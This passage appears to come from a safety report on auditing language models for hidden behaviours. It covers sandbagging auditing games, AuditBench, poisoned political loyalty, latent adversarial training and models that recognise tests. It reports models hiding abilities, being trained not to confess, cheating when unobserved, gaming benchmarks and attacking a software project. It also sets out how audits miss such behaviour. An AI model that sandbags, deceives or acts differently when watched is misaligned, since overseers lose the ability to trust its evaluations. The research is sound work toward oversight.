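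The UK AI Security Institute then ran a harder game about sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team built five models. Two imitated a weaker model on some tests unless the input contained a password, and the other three were honest. One sandbagger's password was a list of tools indented with two spaces instead of four. The red team also gave some models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

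The auditors, a blue team of three or four people, had the models' weights throughout. In the first phase, they could read transcripts, try prompts and examine internal activity, but they couldn't train the models. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that they were confident only one of the five, Cedar, should be deployed, but Cedar was a sandbagger.

| Game and team | Access | Time | Result |
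|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, three teams | Weights and training data | Up to three days | All three found it |
| Hidden objective, fourth team | Queries only | Up to three days | Did not find it |
| Sandbagging, first phase | Weights, but no training | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Sandbagging, second phase | Weights and training | Another 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |

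In the second phase, training Cedar on a single correct answer brought out its hidden ability, and the auditors raised their estimate that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. But they ran out of time to try this on the hacking test where the other sandbagger was underperforming. They became less suspicious of that model and reached the wrong conclusion about it.

Taylor and colleagues later found that a single correct example from the relevant test restored both sandbaggers to full performance. It also improved some of the honest models, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. The behaviour was therefore easier to remove than to detect. The researchers caution that models with passwords may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms for reasons of its own.

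### Later games with more models

The earlier games used only a few models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 by giving each of 14 hidden behaviours to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in four ways, and trained the models not to confess. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation, and one correct guess counted as a success.

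The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with an ordinary chat interface. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second model to write many different openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best black-box tools, and one meant to make the model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

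The best tool's success depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It helped much less with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confession. An auditor who had practised only on models trained on documents would be far too confident about models trained on examples.

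The three teams that succeeded in the 2025 game had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show which of the two helped. Lamerton and Roger's experiment suggests that the data can matter more than the weights. They trained Qwen models of three sizes to encourage users with extreme views to take violent or illegal action that would benefit a particular politician. In the right circumstances, the models did this about 70% of the time.

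Auditors who could only query the models tried five standard techniques, drawing 30 responses with each. They never detected a model's loyalty to a politician without knowing which politician it favoured, even when they knew what kind of user would activate the loyalty. Once they knew the politician, the most successful technique worked 17% of the time on one of the models. By contrast, a language model that read samples of the training data could pick out poisoned examples even when they were a small share of the total, though less precisely as the share fell.

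### How much a clean audit rules out

The success rates in such games help to show what a failed search is worth. Let *p* be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a certain hidden behaviour, and *d* the probability that the audit would find it if it were there. If the audit never raises false alarms, the probability that the behaviour is still there after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

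If *p* is 10%, a clean result from AuditBench's basic agent, for which *d* is 0.355, lowers the probability only to 6.7%. A clean result with the best tool lowers it to 4.5%, and one from an audit that found 90% of hidden behaviours would lower it to 1.1%. Repeating the same audit helps less than one might expect, because it may miss the same behaviours every time.

In practice, nobody knows *d* for the behaviour that matters. Every AuditBench model had a hidden behaviour, so the agent had to guess what it was, not whether there was one. The game also didn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a normal model, which was the blue team's main problem in the sandbagging game. Researchers chose all of these behaviours, and one that arose by accident could be easier or harder to find.

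### Searching descriptions instead of inputs

Some conditions are impossible for a tester to create. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of a particular 617-digit number that nobody can factor. No red team can write that prompt today, but someone may be able to in the future.

Christiano proposed a way around this in 2019, and Hubinger developed it the same year under the name "relaxed adversarial training". The adversary no longer has to produce an input, only to describe one:

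1. The adversary proposes a description, such as "the input contains the factors of this number".
2. An overseer examines the model's internal workings and estimates how likely it is to misbehave on an input that fits the description.
3. The developer trains the model to reduce this estimate.

In Hubinger's version, the adversary looks for the description α that maximises

P(α) · P(misbehaviour | α),

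where P(α) is the probability that the model will meet such an input in use. The difficulty lies in the second step, because the overseer has to predict the model's response to an input that nobody can show it. This would require a much better understanding of the model's internal workings than researchers have today.

Latent adversarial training is a more practical relative of this idea. It searches internal states directly, as in the tampering attacks that add a change δ to the model's activity *h*. The developer looks for weights θ that keep the harm low even under the worst small change:

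minimise over θ the maximum of L(θ, h + δ), for all δ no larger than ε.

The search is meant to reach the state that a trigger would cause, without anyone having to find the trigger. In 2024, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that this kind of training removed backdoors more effectively than ordinary fine-tuning when the developer didn't know the trigger.

The search may also flag harmful responses in states that no input can produce. In the earlier example of a model with 4,000 numbers for each token, 20 tokens have about 10³⁸⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible states but only about 10⁹⁰ possible strings. Almost none of the states correspond to text, so training away a harmful response in one of them could make the model worse for no benefit.

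A model can also withstand a search of its internal states and still behave harmfully on some input. The search would rule out harm on every input if it covered every state that an input could produce. But it usually stays close to the states that ordinary prompts produce, and a trigger might produce a state far outside that range. Scale AI's testers got a model trained with latent adversarial training to comply with most of their harmful requests just by talking to it.

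The blue team in the sandbagging game did not search the models' internal states. After the game, Taylor and colleagues tested whether adding random noise to the models' activity would disrupt the sandbagging. This showed some promise, but they already knew which models were sandbagging, so it isn't strong evidence that the method would have changed the outcome.

### Models that notice tests

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in the same situation elsewhere. That assumption is becoming harder to defend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

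A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. If it wondered about this just as often in ordinary use, it wouldn't be telling tests apart from real work. Anthropic's own measure comes closer to showing whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge then rated how far this awareness had shaped what the model did (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The judge linked the awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

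One small experiment measured the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single environment. Fable 5.2 also cheated on almost none of the other tempting tasks, yet it exploited flaws in a standard programming benchmark that was not designed to tempt models to cheat.

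Other developers' models show similar signs. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models' awareness of tests rose from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

### Why recognition weakens a clean result

Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests. It misbehaves at a rate *s* when it recognises a test and at a rate *r* when it takes the situation to be real. The tester will observe a rate of

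a · s + (1 − a) · r.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of the tests it does recognise, and that it recognises 90% of them. It would then misbehave in 1% of tests on average, and a tester would have a 37% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 100 tests. If the model never recognised a test, that chance would be about 0.003%. If it recognised every test, the tester would never see misbehaviour, however many tests they ran.

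In that last case, real use is the trigger, as the "deployment" marker was in *Sleeper Agents*, and the red team can't include real use in a test. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) concludes that if models can recognise red teaming and hold back, finding no failures is no longer strong evidence of robustness. Apollo Research (2026) adds that the problem may become harder to detect, because more capable models will probably be better at hiding that they have noticed the test.

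A model's recognition that it is being tested doesn't weaken a bad result in the same way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created in simulation the July incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real.

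It can be difficult to tell whether better training has improved a newer model's behaviour or the model has only become better at noticing tests, because both would produce the same clean transcripts. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagreed about this when newer models behaved better than Mythos 5.

### Making realism part of the threat model

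A threat model usually describes what an attacker can do. For tests of a model's own behaviour, it should also describe whether the files, people and tools shown to the model look genuine, whether the task resembles the model's normal work, and whether anything in the prompt suggests a test. Two red teams with the same access and budget can get different results if one builds a less convincing setting.

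Developers can partly measure how much a model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested by repeating a test with and without an obvious sign, as peralice did, and reporting the difference. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* proposes training classifiers on a model's internal activity to find out whether it distinguishes tests from real use. If the classifiers can tell the two apart, the model has that information available, though it may not be using it. Failure is harder to interpret because the classifiers may be too weak.

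Evaluators can also make the setting more like real work. To test whether models would sabotage safety research, AISI simulates the research tasks they carry out inside AI companies. It has improved these simulations since its first results in 2025. But even a perfect simulation of today's work can't include situations that haven't arisen yet.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have a severe harmful tendency that appears across most situations and that its tests have missed. For undiscovered tendencies that appear only in certain contexts, it argues instead that the expected harm is low and that the company's other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The report acknowledges that models may notice tests more often than Anthropic believes and that some context-dependent tendencies may be harder to find and more harmful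 than expected. The argument about safeguards is easier to defend than a claim that no such tendency exists, because monitoring and restricted access can limit the damage from a behaviour whose trigger nobody has found.
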